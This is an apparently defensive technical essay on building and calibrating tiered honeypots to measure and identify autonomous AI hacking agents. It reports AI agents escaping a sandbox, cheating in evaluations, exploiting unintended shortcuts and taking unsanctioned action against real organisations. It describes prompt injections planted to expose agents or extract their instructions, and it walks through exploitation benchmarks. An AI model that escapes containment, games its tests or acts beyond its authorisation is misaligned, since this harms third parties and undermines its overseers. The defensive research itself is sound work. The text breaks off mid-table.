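One remedy is to show each visitor only one machine at first. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use a router that tracks each client and selects which copy of a web application responds. A similar router could assign each new visitor to a random tier, with the next tier up hidden behind it. This would create four short chains: 15 minutes then 1 hour, 1 hour then 4 hours, and so on. A quarter of visitors would start at the 16-hour tier without first clearing an easier one. The middle tiers would come first for some visitors and second for others, which would show whether position affects the results. However, Roh and colleagues warn that the router treats an attacker that changes its identity as a new client. An agent could therefore keep returning under new identities until it drew an easy tier.

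Hints can also recover some of the information that a chain loses. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes a contest about industrial control systems in which solving one challenge helped with the next, and the organisers gave hints when necessary. A decoy could give hints discreetly, for example by placing the password for the 4-hour tier in a log file after a visitor had failed at the 1-hour tier for long enough. The operator would record the failure and still see an attempt at the 4-hour tier. The hint shouldn't come too early, though, because the visitor might have succeeded with another ten minutes.

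### Where canary tokens mark progress

To score a visit, the operator needs a definite event that counts as getting past a tier, and canary tokens can provide one. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the four kinds of token that Spitzner identified: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. In the five-tier set, each defence would have a token behind it that a visitor could obtain only by getting past it.

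Recording more than one event per tier would separate visitors that only looked at the machine from those that attacked it, and only an attack should count as an attempt. Lenny Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a decoy that sends one alert when a visitor lists the available tools and another when it calls one. A canary token can add a third alert when the visitor uses the fake cloud key it has stolen. If each visit gets a different key, later use of a key from another address also shows that the two addresses are connected.

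Tokens that an agent can reach without breaking in produce false successes. Roh and colleagues tested their defence against ARTEX, an open-source attack system that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions. They planted fake secrets as lures, and ARTEX could reach some of them without breaking in. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. An operator who took having a secret as proof of a break-in would have wrongly counted those 20 runs as successes. A token used as bait in front of a defence must therefore be different from the one behind it.

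### What difficulty does to who comes

Barron and Nikiforakis (2017), in *Picky Attackers*, varied a honeypot's location, difficulty of entry and file contents to see how each affected visitors. They ran 102 imitation Linux servers for four months and recorded 12 million connections from about 38,000 addresses.

The experiment had three rounds. In Round 1, 42 honeypots accepted any password within three tries. In Round 2, 42 honeypots each had a fixed password from a list of common ones, excluding the 20 most popular. In Round 3, 18 honeypots had passwords that were very hard to guess, but the researchers posted the passwords on hacker forums and text-sharing sites, pretending to be criminals with stolen logins to sell.

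| | Round 1: any password | Round 2: common password | Round 3: leaked password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful logins | 210,848 | 1,383 | 93 |
| Logins used to relay traffic | 66% | 15% | 17% |
| Sessions by people | 434 | 40 | 42 |
| People's share of sessions with commands | 0.93% | 7.13% | 70% |

Between Rounds 1 and 2, people's share of the sessions with commands rose almost eightfold, while the number of sessions by people fell by about 90%. The harder password kept out most people and an even larger share of scripts. Successful logins fell from about 5,143 a day to 32, so an operator who wants similar numbers of visitors to get past every tier would need far more copies of the harder decoys. Because the rounds ran one after another, a shift in traffic could account for some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain a 160-fold drop.

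Round 3 demanded the least skill of the three rounds, although it looks the hardest, because its visitors could read the password in a forum post. The 70% share of people among its visitors reflects where the researchers advertised. None of the rounds required a visitor to find a flaw, so the study is better evidence about persistence and interest than about ability.

Round 2 also showed that the visitor inside a honeypot may not be the one that got past its defence. About 41% of the addresses that logged in did so after five or fewer failed guesses, which suggests that somebody else had found the password and passed it on. These addresses accounted for 39 of the 40 sessions by people. In a graded set, setting a different password for each visitor would expose such sharing, which might otherwise lead the operator to credit one agent with another's work.

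File contents affected what people did but had little effect on scripts. Barron and Nikiforakis left some honeypots empty, filled others with randomly generated files, and gave the rest believable documents, music and photographs. People accounted for 59 of the 61 sessions in which a visitor looked into users' home folders, and these visitors ran more commands when the files were believable. Honeypots on Amazon's cloud received many more connections than those on a smaller provider, perhaps partly because Amazon publishes its address ranges. The study predates AI hacking agents, which could resemble the scripts in some of these respects and the people in others.

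### Bait and realism

Most logins in Round 1 led to attempts to relay traffic, and about half of the addresses that tried this never ran a command. A visitor with that aim has no reason to attack the next tier, so the bait has to be something a loose agent would want and can get only by breaking in further. Computing power and access to language models are obvious candidates. *OllamaDrama* (2026) presents a honeypot that poses as an exposed server for running such models.

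The bait should be the same on every tier. If the 64-hour tier appeared to hold a fortune and the 1-hour tier held worthless files, a difference in the number of attempts would reflect how much the agent wanted the bait as well as how difficult the tier was. But real companies usually guard valuable things better, so a fortune behind a 15-minute defence looks suspicious. A company's backup archive might work on all five tiers, since some companies guard their backups carefully and others forget about them. Zeltser also recommends giving fake tools names that sound like internal services, because a generic name such as "query" feels like bait.

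Harder tiers need more realism because visitors spend longer there. A visitor may spend only two minutes at the 15-minute tier, so a few plausible files are enough. At the 64-hour tier, it may read old emails, compare dates and notice that nobody has logged in for months.

Language models make this scenery cheap. Roh and colleagues had two AI agents read an application's source code and plan its decoy pages and fake credentials, at a median cost of $2.0 to $2.4 and in 7 to 16 minutes per application. At those prices, plans for 20 versions of each of five tiers would cost at most about $240. Building and timing the defences would cost much more. tl;dr sec's *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity* describes Knossos, a commercial system that learns how a customer names and arranges its cloud resources and builds matching decoys. A simulator adds everyday activity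 so the decoys don't look staged.

A language model can also simulate the whole machine by generating a reply to every command. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) found that such honeypots kept AI agents engaged for an average of 78.5 requests, against 30.7 for rule-based ones, although nothing in them could really be exploited. This makes them poor instruments for measuring ability, because the model's replies determine whether an exploit appears to work. The model may report a successful break-in because the command looked convincing, or reject an exploit that would have worked on the real program.

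Inconsistency distorts the measurement more subtly. Suppose a visitor lists a folder and sees a configuration file that it needs for the 4-hour tier. Ten commands later, the model running the decoy replies that the file doesn't exist. The visitor gives up, and the log shows a failure that the decoy caused. *SoK* cites a study in which graduate students judged over 1,400 replies from an early model, GPT-3.5, and found only 52% convincing. Newer models are much better, but tests of single replies can miss contradictions between replies. *LLMHoney* (2025) acknowledges that its test used 138 commands, mostly in isolation, whereas real attackers expect their earlier actions to have changed the system.

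Honeypots that adapt to their visitors make results harder to compare. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) suggests that groups of AI agents could imitate a complex network and adjust to each attacker. That would be useful for studying an attacker's methods, but two visitors would no longer face the same test. Knossos also uses the results of one round to shape the next, so an agent could appear to get worse because its decoys had improved.

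It is sensible to have language models write the decoy's background content before deployment, keep that content fixed, and use real software for every defence that counts towards the score. Roh and colleagues used a similar design, in which a router moved suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the real application and an automatic grader could check whether an exploit worked there. ARTEX succeeded on 20 of 40 tasks with no defence in place. With the two versions of the defence, it succeeded on the copy in 14 and 21 of the 40. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the differences may be due to chance, but real exploits clearly still worked on the copy and the grader could score them.

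### Containment and legal limits

An operator who invites attackers has to stop them from using the decoy against others. In *Picky Attackers*, visitors tried to relay traffic to more than 158,000 destinations, and 1,331 addresses sent requests meant for a single server owned by Kraft Foods. The honeypots recorded these requests and forwarded none of them. Visitors also couldn't run their own programs, and Barron and Nikiforakis accepted that they would miss some observations as a result.

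The harder tiers can't be so restrictive, because a visitor may need to run its own tools to get past them. Outgoing traffic is the most difficult case, since blocking it can reveal the decoy. *SoK* describes a tool that spammers used in 2004 to test suspected relays. The tool tried to connect back to the spammer's machine through the relay, and if the relay reported success but no connection arrived, the relay was a honeypot. Allowing a little outgoing traffic would make the decoy more convincing, but a skilled agent may need only that much to attack someone else. The operator should block all outgoing traffic and accept that some visitors will leave.

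Containment has to be strongest around the hardest tiers, since any agent that clears them has shown that it can find unknown flaws. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026, so a single layer of isolation isn't enough. *ICSLure* (2025), which describes a very realistic decoy of an industrial control system, warns that an attacker could use one of the decoy's controllers as a foothold in the network the decoy was meant to protect. Knossos has three layers of isolation: a separate network, limits on what each account may do, and rules that apply across the whole organisation. For a 64-hour tier, it would be reasonable to add separate hardware that shares no administrator passwords with other systems.

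The decoys also shouldn't make a loose agent more capable. They can advertise computing power, but they should have slow processors and erase themselves after each visit, and a fake language-model server can send stored replies instead of running a model. Zeltser advises against using real credentials, even temporarily. The operator's logs also need protection because they may contain working attacks. Roh and colleagues withheld their attackers' full transcripts for this reason.

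People will also visit the decoys, and the logs will record what they type. Barron and Nikiforakis used internet addresses only to count visitors and locate them roughly, and their university's ethics board decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. An operator tracking an agent's improvement would have to keep addresses for months and try to link them, which is more intrusive. Under EU data-protection law an internet address can count as personal data, so the operator needs a lawful basis for keeping it and a date for deleting it. If the decoys share an entrance with a real service, innocent customers could end up in a decoy. In 117 recorded runs, Roh and colleagues' router never misdirected a program that imitated ordinary browsing, but they still advise operators to keep a way to release misdirected users.

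Striking back is generally illegal. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both criminalise unauthorised access to computers, and neither has a general exception for victims pursuing an attacker. Striking back could also hurt the wrong party, since a loose agent may be running on a machine it has hijacked from a hospital or a school. A token that reports its own use is much safer legally than a program that searches the visitor's computer once the visitor has copied it there. Hidden text aimed at AI agents is harder to classify. Asking an agent to describe itself, as Eicher and colleagues did, seems fairly harmless, but instructing it to run commands on its host could amount to breaking into that host through the agent.

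## Calibrating the tiers on agents of known ability

Even experts can misjudge how hard their own defences are to break. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy network. According to Constantin, it built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tried them on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said staff had expected it to last much longer.

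AISI could at least see which models had performed differently than it expected. A decoy operator who makes the same mistake may not notice, because the error becomes part of the visitor's score. If a tier labelled 64 hours really takes a skilled person four, the operator could overestimate the ability of an agent that clears it by a factor of sixteen. The operator can catch such errors beforehand by *calibrating* the tiers, which means measuring their difficulty with people and agents of known ability.

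### Running known agents on every tier

Calibration has five steps:

1. A tester follows the intended route through each finished decoy, to confirm that it works.
2. Several skilled people attack each tier without knowing the route, and the operator records their times.
3. The operator runs a range of known agents on every tier, many times each.
4. The operator fits an item response model, a statistical model that gives the chance of success from the gap between an agent's ability and a tier's difficulty.
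5. When a stronger model comes out, the operator runs it on every tier and fits the difficulties again.

A known agent here means a specific combination of model, harness and budget. The calibration set should include some old, weak agents, because if every agent always clears the two easiest tiers, the results can't show which of the two is harder. Models with downloadable weights make good permanent reference points because the operator can keep running the same copy for years, whereas a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

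Suppose that an operator gives three known agents 20 runs on each tier and gets these invented results:

| Intended human time | Measured human time | Older agent | Middle agent | Newest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 hour | 1.2 hours | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 16 hours | 14 hours | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
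| 64 hours | 60 hours | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

People get past the 4-hour tier much faster than the 16-hour tier, but all three agents succeed less often on the 4-hour tier. The newest agent would clear the 16-hour tier and fail the 4-hour one about 38% of the time (0.85 × 0.45), which would puzzle an operator who relied on the human times.

The operator could rebuild the 4-hour tier, or keep it and correct its difficulty. The newest agent's success rate there is 55%, between its 85% on the 16-hour tier and 20% on the 64-hour tier. Interpolating between those two tiers, using the log-odds of success and the logarithm of measured human time, gives the 4-hour tier a difficulty of about 29 hours for this agent. A proper fit would use all the agents and several versions of each tier, so that one odd decoy couldn't distort the scale much.

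Twenty runs still leave a wide margin of error. After 11 successes in 20, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. It makes sense to add runs where the results are least certain, and AISI's open-source tool optstop does this for evaluations of language models.

Every run must also start from a clean copy of the decoy. When Tracebit built its test network, some agents found footholds that earlier agents had left behind, which would make a tier look too easy. Others completed attacks that the scoring program missed, which would make it look too hard. The company now creates a blank environment for each test. It runs every model ten times per technique and compares the results with a control.

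The copies should have no route to the internet, because calibration involves telling capable agents to attack systems. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

### Telling a weak agent from a faulty decoy

An agent may fail because it is too weak or because something is wrong with the decoy, and the log may not show which. Honeyval, which Vero and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes tests that help separate these explanations. It uses 16 backend applications, which are server programs that handle requests from websites and apps. In the main task, an AI hacking agent attacks a honeypot in which a language model imitates one of these applications.

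The agent gets one of four goals: download a script onto the server, delete a database table, change an administrator's password, or steal data stored in a browser. On a real application, a program can check whether the agent has achieved the goal, without relying on the agent's own report.

Two control tasks accompany the main one. In the first, the same agent attacks real versions of the application, one with an exploitable flaw and one without. This measures the agent's ability and how often it mistakes a real application for a honeypot. In the second, the honeypot receives ordinary requests, and tests check whether it replies as the real application would. If an agent can exploit the flawed application but makes no progress on the honeypot, the operator should attribute the failure to the honeypot.

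Vero and colleagues found that the attackers were capable. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, exploited the real flawed applications in 98.8% of runs. The honeypots passed between 71.2% and 97.5% of the functional tests, depending on which language model generated the replies. Agents correctly identified the honeypots 24% of the time on average, often citing slow replies or replies that contradicted earlier ones. Google's Gemini CLI reported honeypots more often than the other agents, but it also mistook real applications for honeypots at a similarly high rate, so its reports did little to distinguish the two.

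A graded set needs both controls. The version without a flaw also lets the operator record which exploits each known agent attempts when it can't break in, how long it keeps trying and how it leaves. The operator can then compare an unknown visitor's departure with those records. A visitor that leaves after two minutes, when known agents of similar skill usually try for an hour, probably wasn't trying to get in.

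### How a decoy's contents change its difficulty

Two decoys with the same flaw can differ in difficulty because of the documents and services around it. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (October 2026) describes tests of seven models in a controlled environment on Amazon's cloud. Each agent started with limited permissions and had two hours to exploit weaknesses, reach data or gain more privileges. The baseline environment contained ordinary canary tokens. Tracebit then added nine kinds of deceptive material, separately and all together, without changing the vulnerabilities.

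With all nine present, OpenAI's Astra spent nearly nine times as long in the environment and completed fewer than half as many objectives. One of the nine was a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries. Some agents treated it as accurate and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited, but Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. A single difficulty figure therefore could not describe the report's effect on all the models.

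Tracebit sells decoys, so it benefits when deception appears to work, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effects it reports. But it also published the Astra result, which is awkward for a company that sells decoys. For graded decoys, it makes sense to leave out material that misdirects visitors, finish all the background content before calibrating, and recalibrate if any of that content changes.

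The tests also show that average times can mislead. Tracebit averaged the time to the first objective over only the runs that reached one. With one technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber reached no objective in six of its ten runs, so the average excluded those six. A tier that stops all but the fastest runs could therefore look quick to beat. The median that this method uses for human testers avoids the problem because it includes testers who never got in.

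### Harness and budget

A model's name says surprisingly little about how well it will attack. Vero and colleagues ran two models on the flawed applications, first in a simple harness with two tools and then in a coding tool from the model's own developer:

| Model | Success in the simple harness | Success in the developer's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 88.8% |

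Changing the harness added 30 percentage points to each model's success rate, while changing the model within the same kind of harness shifted it by only 10. An operator who calibrated with the simple harness might conclude that a visitor with a 90% success rate was a much better model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it could be Gemini 3 Flash with better tools. The prompt also matters, but its effect is less predictable. Telling the agent that it might face a honeypot and should hide its intentions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 55% to 70% in the simple harness but lowered Gemini 3 Flash from 60% to 52.5%.

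Budgets matter most for the strongest models. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 real software flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. With two hours per task and common protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. But Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%, so these counts probably understate what both could do.

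Wang and colleagues then gave two of the models six hours per task. The weaker one, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved nearly all of its roughly 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. A short time limit therefore makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is. AISI likewise found that raising agents' compute limits changed their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

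An agent outside monitoring may have days to spend on one decoy, so the operator should run each known model at several time budgets, such as two hours, a day and a week, and treat each pairing of model and budget as a separate agent in the fit. An unknown agent that clears the 16-hour tier might match a strong model after two hours or a weaker one after a day. In either case, the operator learns what the model and its time budget can achieve together, which is the ability that matters for defence.

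### Impossible tasks and accidental shortcuts

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke out in July 2026, also contains tasks that can't be solved. Its tasks come from real flaws, some of which let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the benchmark creators' estimate that only 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with common protections switched off. That would leave about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, and failing one of them is no evidence of an agent's ability or lack of it.

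Mythos Preview's success rate is 17% if the impossible tasks are counted, but would be between 25% and 29% on the tasks that are probably solvable. Counting the impossible tasks makes the models' absolute scores too low, though their ranking can still be correct because they all faced the same tasks.

A graded decoy set would be affected more because it has so few items. If the only 64-hour decoy is impossible, an agent that could clear a 1,000-hour tier will still fail it, and the operator may conclude that the agent's ability is below 64 hours. Calibration runs alone can't reveal the fault, since agents score zero on both a very hard tier and an impossible one. The procedure therefore starts with a tester following the route to the end.

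Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every task, because such attacks are extremely difficult to write. A decoy operator who plants a flaw can more easily write an attack alongside it, then run that attack automatically after every software update to check that the update hasn't fixed the flaw.

Impossible tasks also penalise agents that correctly give up on them. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on 15. But Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that a flaw wasn't exploitable, and its average cost per task was $3.40, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6. Some of those conclusions may have been correct. Without knowing which tasks were possible, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to weaker hacking rather than quitting more readily.

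Refusals can also produce false failures. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had arranged for the companies to disable their outer safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 didn't reach its first action in 88.2% of cases. Counting such runs as failures would make every tier look harder than it is. It's better to disable the safeguards where the developer permits it and to leave the remaining refusals out of the fit.

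The opposite fault is a shortcut that makes a task too easy. Each ExploitGym task has a secret string that an agent can reach only by breaking in. Mythos Preview captured 226 of these strings, 69 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them through another flaw. The two models are nearly level if any break-in counts, but Mythos Preview leads by 157 to 120 if only the intended flaw counts.

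AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an operator should expect the known agents to cheat sometimes too. The operator could find many of the shortcuts before any real visitor arrives by reading the logs of successful calibration runs. The operator can then close each shortcut or rate it as a separate, easier route.

Hidden differences in solvability also make it risky to rank whole categories of task by difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser as substantially harder than attacks on ordinary programs. Yet Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of the tasks in each category, and GPT-5.5 on 15% of the browser tasks and 14% of the others. The browser tasks may not have been harder for these two models, or more of them may have been solvable. Both models had lower success rates on attacks on the Linux kernel, the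 core of the operating system. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview on 12, although Mythos Preview did better overall, so a set calibrated on one strong model could give misleading estimates for the next.

### Putting the tiers on a human-time scale

AISI already measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time an expert needs. Suppose an agent succeeds on 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is one hour at 80% reliability and four hours at 50%, so anyone who quotes a horizon has to state the reliability too.

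In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, which implies a factor of 5.9 in a year. Later models exceeded the faster trend.

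The February estimate also assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An unmonitored agent might use far more. The estimate's tasks come from what AISI calls a narrow cyber suite, which doesn't test everything that an intrusion into a whole network requires.

The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functions without its source code, a task that AISI said might take an expert about 12 hours. If an expert needed only six hours, the model would still have been about 35 times as fast, but this single success would support a much smaller claim.

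For a decoy operator, published horizons are most useful as a check. If a known model has an 80% horizon of several hours in AISI's tests but clears the 1-hour tier in only 4 of 20 runs, that tier needs investigation. The people who timed it may have been unusually quick, the harness may be poor, or the tier may depend on a skill that the model lacks. The operator shouldn't copy AISI's human times onto the decoys, because a human time depends on the specific task and the people who attempted it.

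### When agents beat the top tier

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls ranges, show how quickly a top tier can become too easy. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. At that stage, according to AISI, the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent paid no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute then built harder ones, leading to Zero Energy, and published these results on December 1:

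| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a company that monitors its network. A decoy's operator usually wants the visitor to stay, so for calibrating decoys the lack of monitoring matters less than the extra starting access. Known agents have to start with exactly the access that a visitor will have. If they start with more, the tier will look too easy.

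At the median price, 20 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on a network this hard would cost about $3,400. Timing five people on a 64-hour tier could take 320 hours of skilled labour, which would almost certainly cost more. An operator could therefore afford many agent runs on the hardest tiers, but might time people on only a few of those tiers.

Zero Energy still separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but it can't rank those two by success. If it were the top tier of a graded set, the operator could put only a lower bound on each one's ability, and an agent that improved further would get the same score. The times suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger, but an unmonitored agent's time also depends on its hardware and how often it pauses, which the operator may not know.

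The results also don't locate the range's difficulty precisely. Each of the three models succeeded in every run or in none, so the difficulty could lie anywhere between the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Runs with intermediate agents, or with GPT-6 Astra on a smaller budget, might produce a mix of successes and failures and narrow it down.

The operator can keep a beaten tier in the set to measure weaker visitors, but needs to add a harder one above it. One quick way is to turn on more protections. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful ExploitGym tasks with common protections enabled, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The operator would have to confirm that the hardened tier was still solvable, and also test it with agents that sometimes succeed on the old tiers, so that the old and new difficulties are on the same scale.

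Published tests are a poor source of harder tiers. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). An agent may also have read about a public test, so the operator should keep the new decoys private.

An operator who waits until agents beat the top tier before building the next one would probably be too late. Suppose that the best agents now succeed half the time on a 64-hour tier, and the operator starts building a 256-hour tier, which takes five months, as Zero Energy did. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the best agents will have reached about 134 hours when the new tier opens, and will reach 256 hours about 4.4 months after that. If ability doubles twice as fast, they will reach 256 hours before it opens. The operator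 therefore needs at least one tested, unused tier ready while the present top tier still stops most agents.

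## Identifying the visitor: script, person, one agent or many

Calibrated tiers measure whatever attacks them, so the operator has to know who or what made each attempt in the log. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a 4-hour tier. In January it makes 20 attempts and succeeds twice. In July it makes 10 more, and a second agent with a 90% success rate also makes 10. The July log will show about 10 successes in 20 attempts. An operator who credited every attempt to one agent would report that its success rate had risen from 10% to 50%, although neither agent had changed.

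To avoid such errors, the operator needs to know whether a visitor is an AI agent, which visits belong to the same actor, and which model and harness the actor uses. An *actor* is the agent, group of agents, script or person that makes a set of related visits.

### Planted instructions and reply times

The honeypot that Reworr ran for Palisade Research in 2024 and 2025 appears to be the first built to pick AI agents out of ordinary attack traffic. It imitated a remote-login server at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract visitors, Reworr used domain names that hinted at government secrets and listed the servers in search engines popular with hackers.

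Reworr hid instructions in the text that a visitor would read after connecting. This technique is called *prompt injection*, which means putting text in a model's input that is meant to make it do something its user didn't ask for. One message, written as an important note from the model's user, asked for the meaningless command "cat8193". Another asked for the same command followed by the name of the first US president. A visitor that answered "Washington" then got a request for a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its owner's instructions.

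A script that sends a fixed list of commands can't answer a question about presidents, but a person can, so Reworr also measured how long visitors took to reply. In laboratory tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds. Most scripted attacks were as fast as the agents, so a quick reply could help rule out a person but not a script.

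The two signs of an agent, following planted instructions and replying quickly, didn't always appear together. One visitor followed a planted instruction and had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds, which fits an agent. Another followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr thinks it was probably a person playing along. That judgement would be less reliable today, because newer models often reason at length before they act.

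### Eight detections in eight million attempts

Reworr found eight possible agents, or about one per million attempts. A test that wrongly flags one scripted attempt in a million would produce about eight false alarms in this traffic, enough to account for all the detections.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged attempt really came from an agent:

chance = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

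The chance that a flagged attempt came from an agent is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of attempts that come from agents, s is the share of agents' attempts that the test catches, and f is the share of other attempts that it wrongly flags. If p and f are both one in a million and s is 75%, the chance is only 43%. If agents made one attempt in 10,000, it would be about 99%. The same alert is therefore more likely to be correct in 2026 than it was in 2024 if agents have come to make a larger share of attempts.

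Nobody knows the real value of f, and it probably differs between the two planted instructions. A script that echoes the server's text might send "cat8193" by accident, but it would hardly ever send "Washington". An operator could measure f by running known scripts against the honeypot. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million would take about three million sessions without a false alarm, which is feasible with scripts but much less so with people.

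One per million is also a rate per attempt, and a single script may make thousands of attempts. If the eight million attempts had come from 80,000 visitors, eight agents would be one visitor in 10,000. An operator has to group the attempts by actor before estimating how common agents are.

The test may also have missed many agents, since it could only flag those that followed a planted instruction. If stronger agents are better at ignoring such instructions, the agents it identifies will be weaker than average, and an estimate of ability based on them alone will be too low.

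### Decoys written for language models

Planted instructions will probably keep exposing some agents. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. Still, a test that doesn't require the agent to follow planted instructions would be more dependable.

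*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for defending against attacking agents. Most of the techniques don't use prompt injection. The defender plants strings of text in places such as logs, file names and web-page comments. "Cloaks" encourage an agent to overlook something valuable, "honey" reveals that a language model is present, and "traps" waste the agent's time or make it give up. With these defences in place, the attacking agents failed on all 11 practice machines in the study.

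Of the defenses in "Cloak, Honey, Trap" (Ayzenshteyn et al.), the honey is the most useful for identifying a visitor. Some characters are invisible, and others look alike on a screen but are different to a computer, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". The paper reports that people and language models read or copy certain strings containing such characters differently. An operator could use one of these strings as a decoy password and check which version the visitor enters. A script or a person using copy and paste would return an exact copy, so the operator has to find out beforehand what each known model returns.

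The cloaks and traps are less suitable for graded decoys because they change a tier's difficulty. Several of them exploit habits that the researchers saw in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, such as exhausting one lead before trying another, and newer models may not share those habits. The success on all 11 machines was in stopping agents, and it doesn't show how often the honey would lead to a person being misidentified as a model.

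Later deployments have drawn more activity but haven't always made visitors easier to identify. Unlike the GreyNoise decoys that mbgsec described, the MCP decoy that ran from May to July 2026 attracted attacks. According to OffSeq, the visitors that exploited it ran 628 shell commands and looked up entries in its store of secrets 248 times. Calls to the decoy's tools rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. These visitors used a protocol designed for AI agents, but any script can use it too, so the protocol alone doesn't identify them.

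A decoy can get much better evidence by posing as the language model itself. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who ran a team of agents through an exposed model server in Amazon's MadPot decoy network. The attacker assigned the agents tasks such as guessing passwords, looking for open ports and inventing cryptocurrency frauds, and set up a chat channel where they could share scan results and ask one another for advice. A decoy operator who can read such requests hardly needs to infer from timing that agents are present. Even a fake server that sends only stored replies could record the first request.

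### The MadPot session

On 3 December 2026, Amazon published an account of the MadPot session in which a visitor carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. The decoy posed as an MCP server with fake tools for fetching cloud credentials and running commands. Sugue reports that the visitor asked for the list of tools and, after reading the descriptions, took 348 milliseconds to pick one and steal decoy credentials with it. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH.

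The visitor then scheduled jobs to keep its access open, mapped the account's storage and users, and requested a key for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It tried five ways of moving the planted data out, switching when one failed, and made no syntax errors in the whole session. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, adds that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart. The longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and coincided with changes of tactic.

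*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. Amazon reasoned that a person couldn't have understood unfamiliar tools so quickly, and that a hard-coded script would have been unable to use them. But it acknowledged that a carefully written script could be as fast.

Intelligence analysts have a method for cases like this. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which an analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The analyst then rejects the explanations with the most evidence against them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help. Applied to the MadPot session, the method gives roughly this table:

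| Observation | Person typing | Script | Agent acting alone | Person directing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
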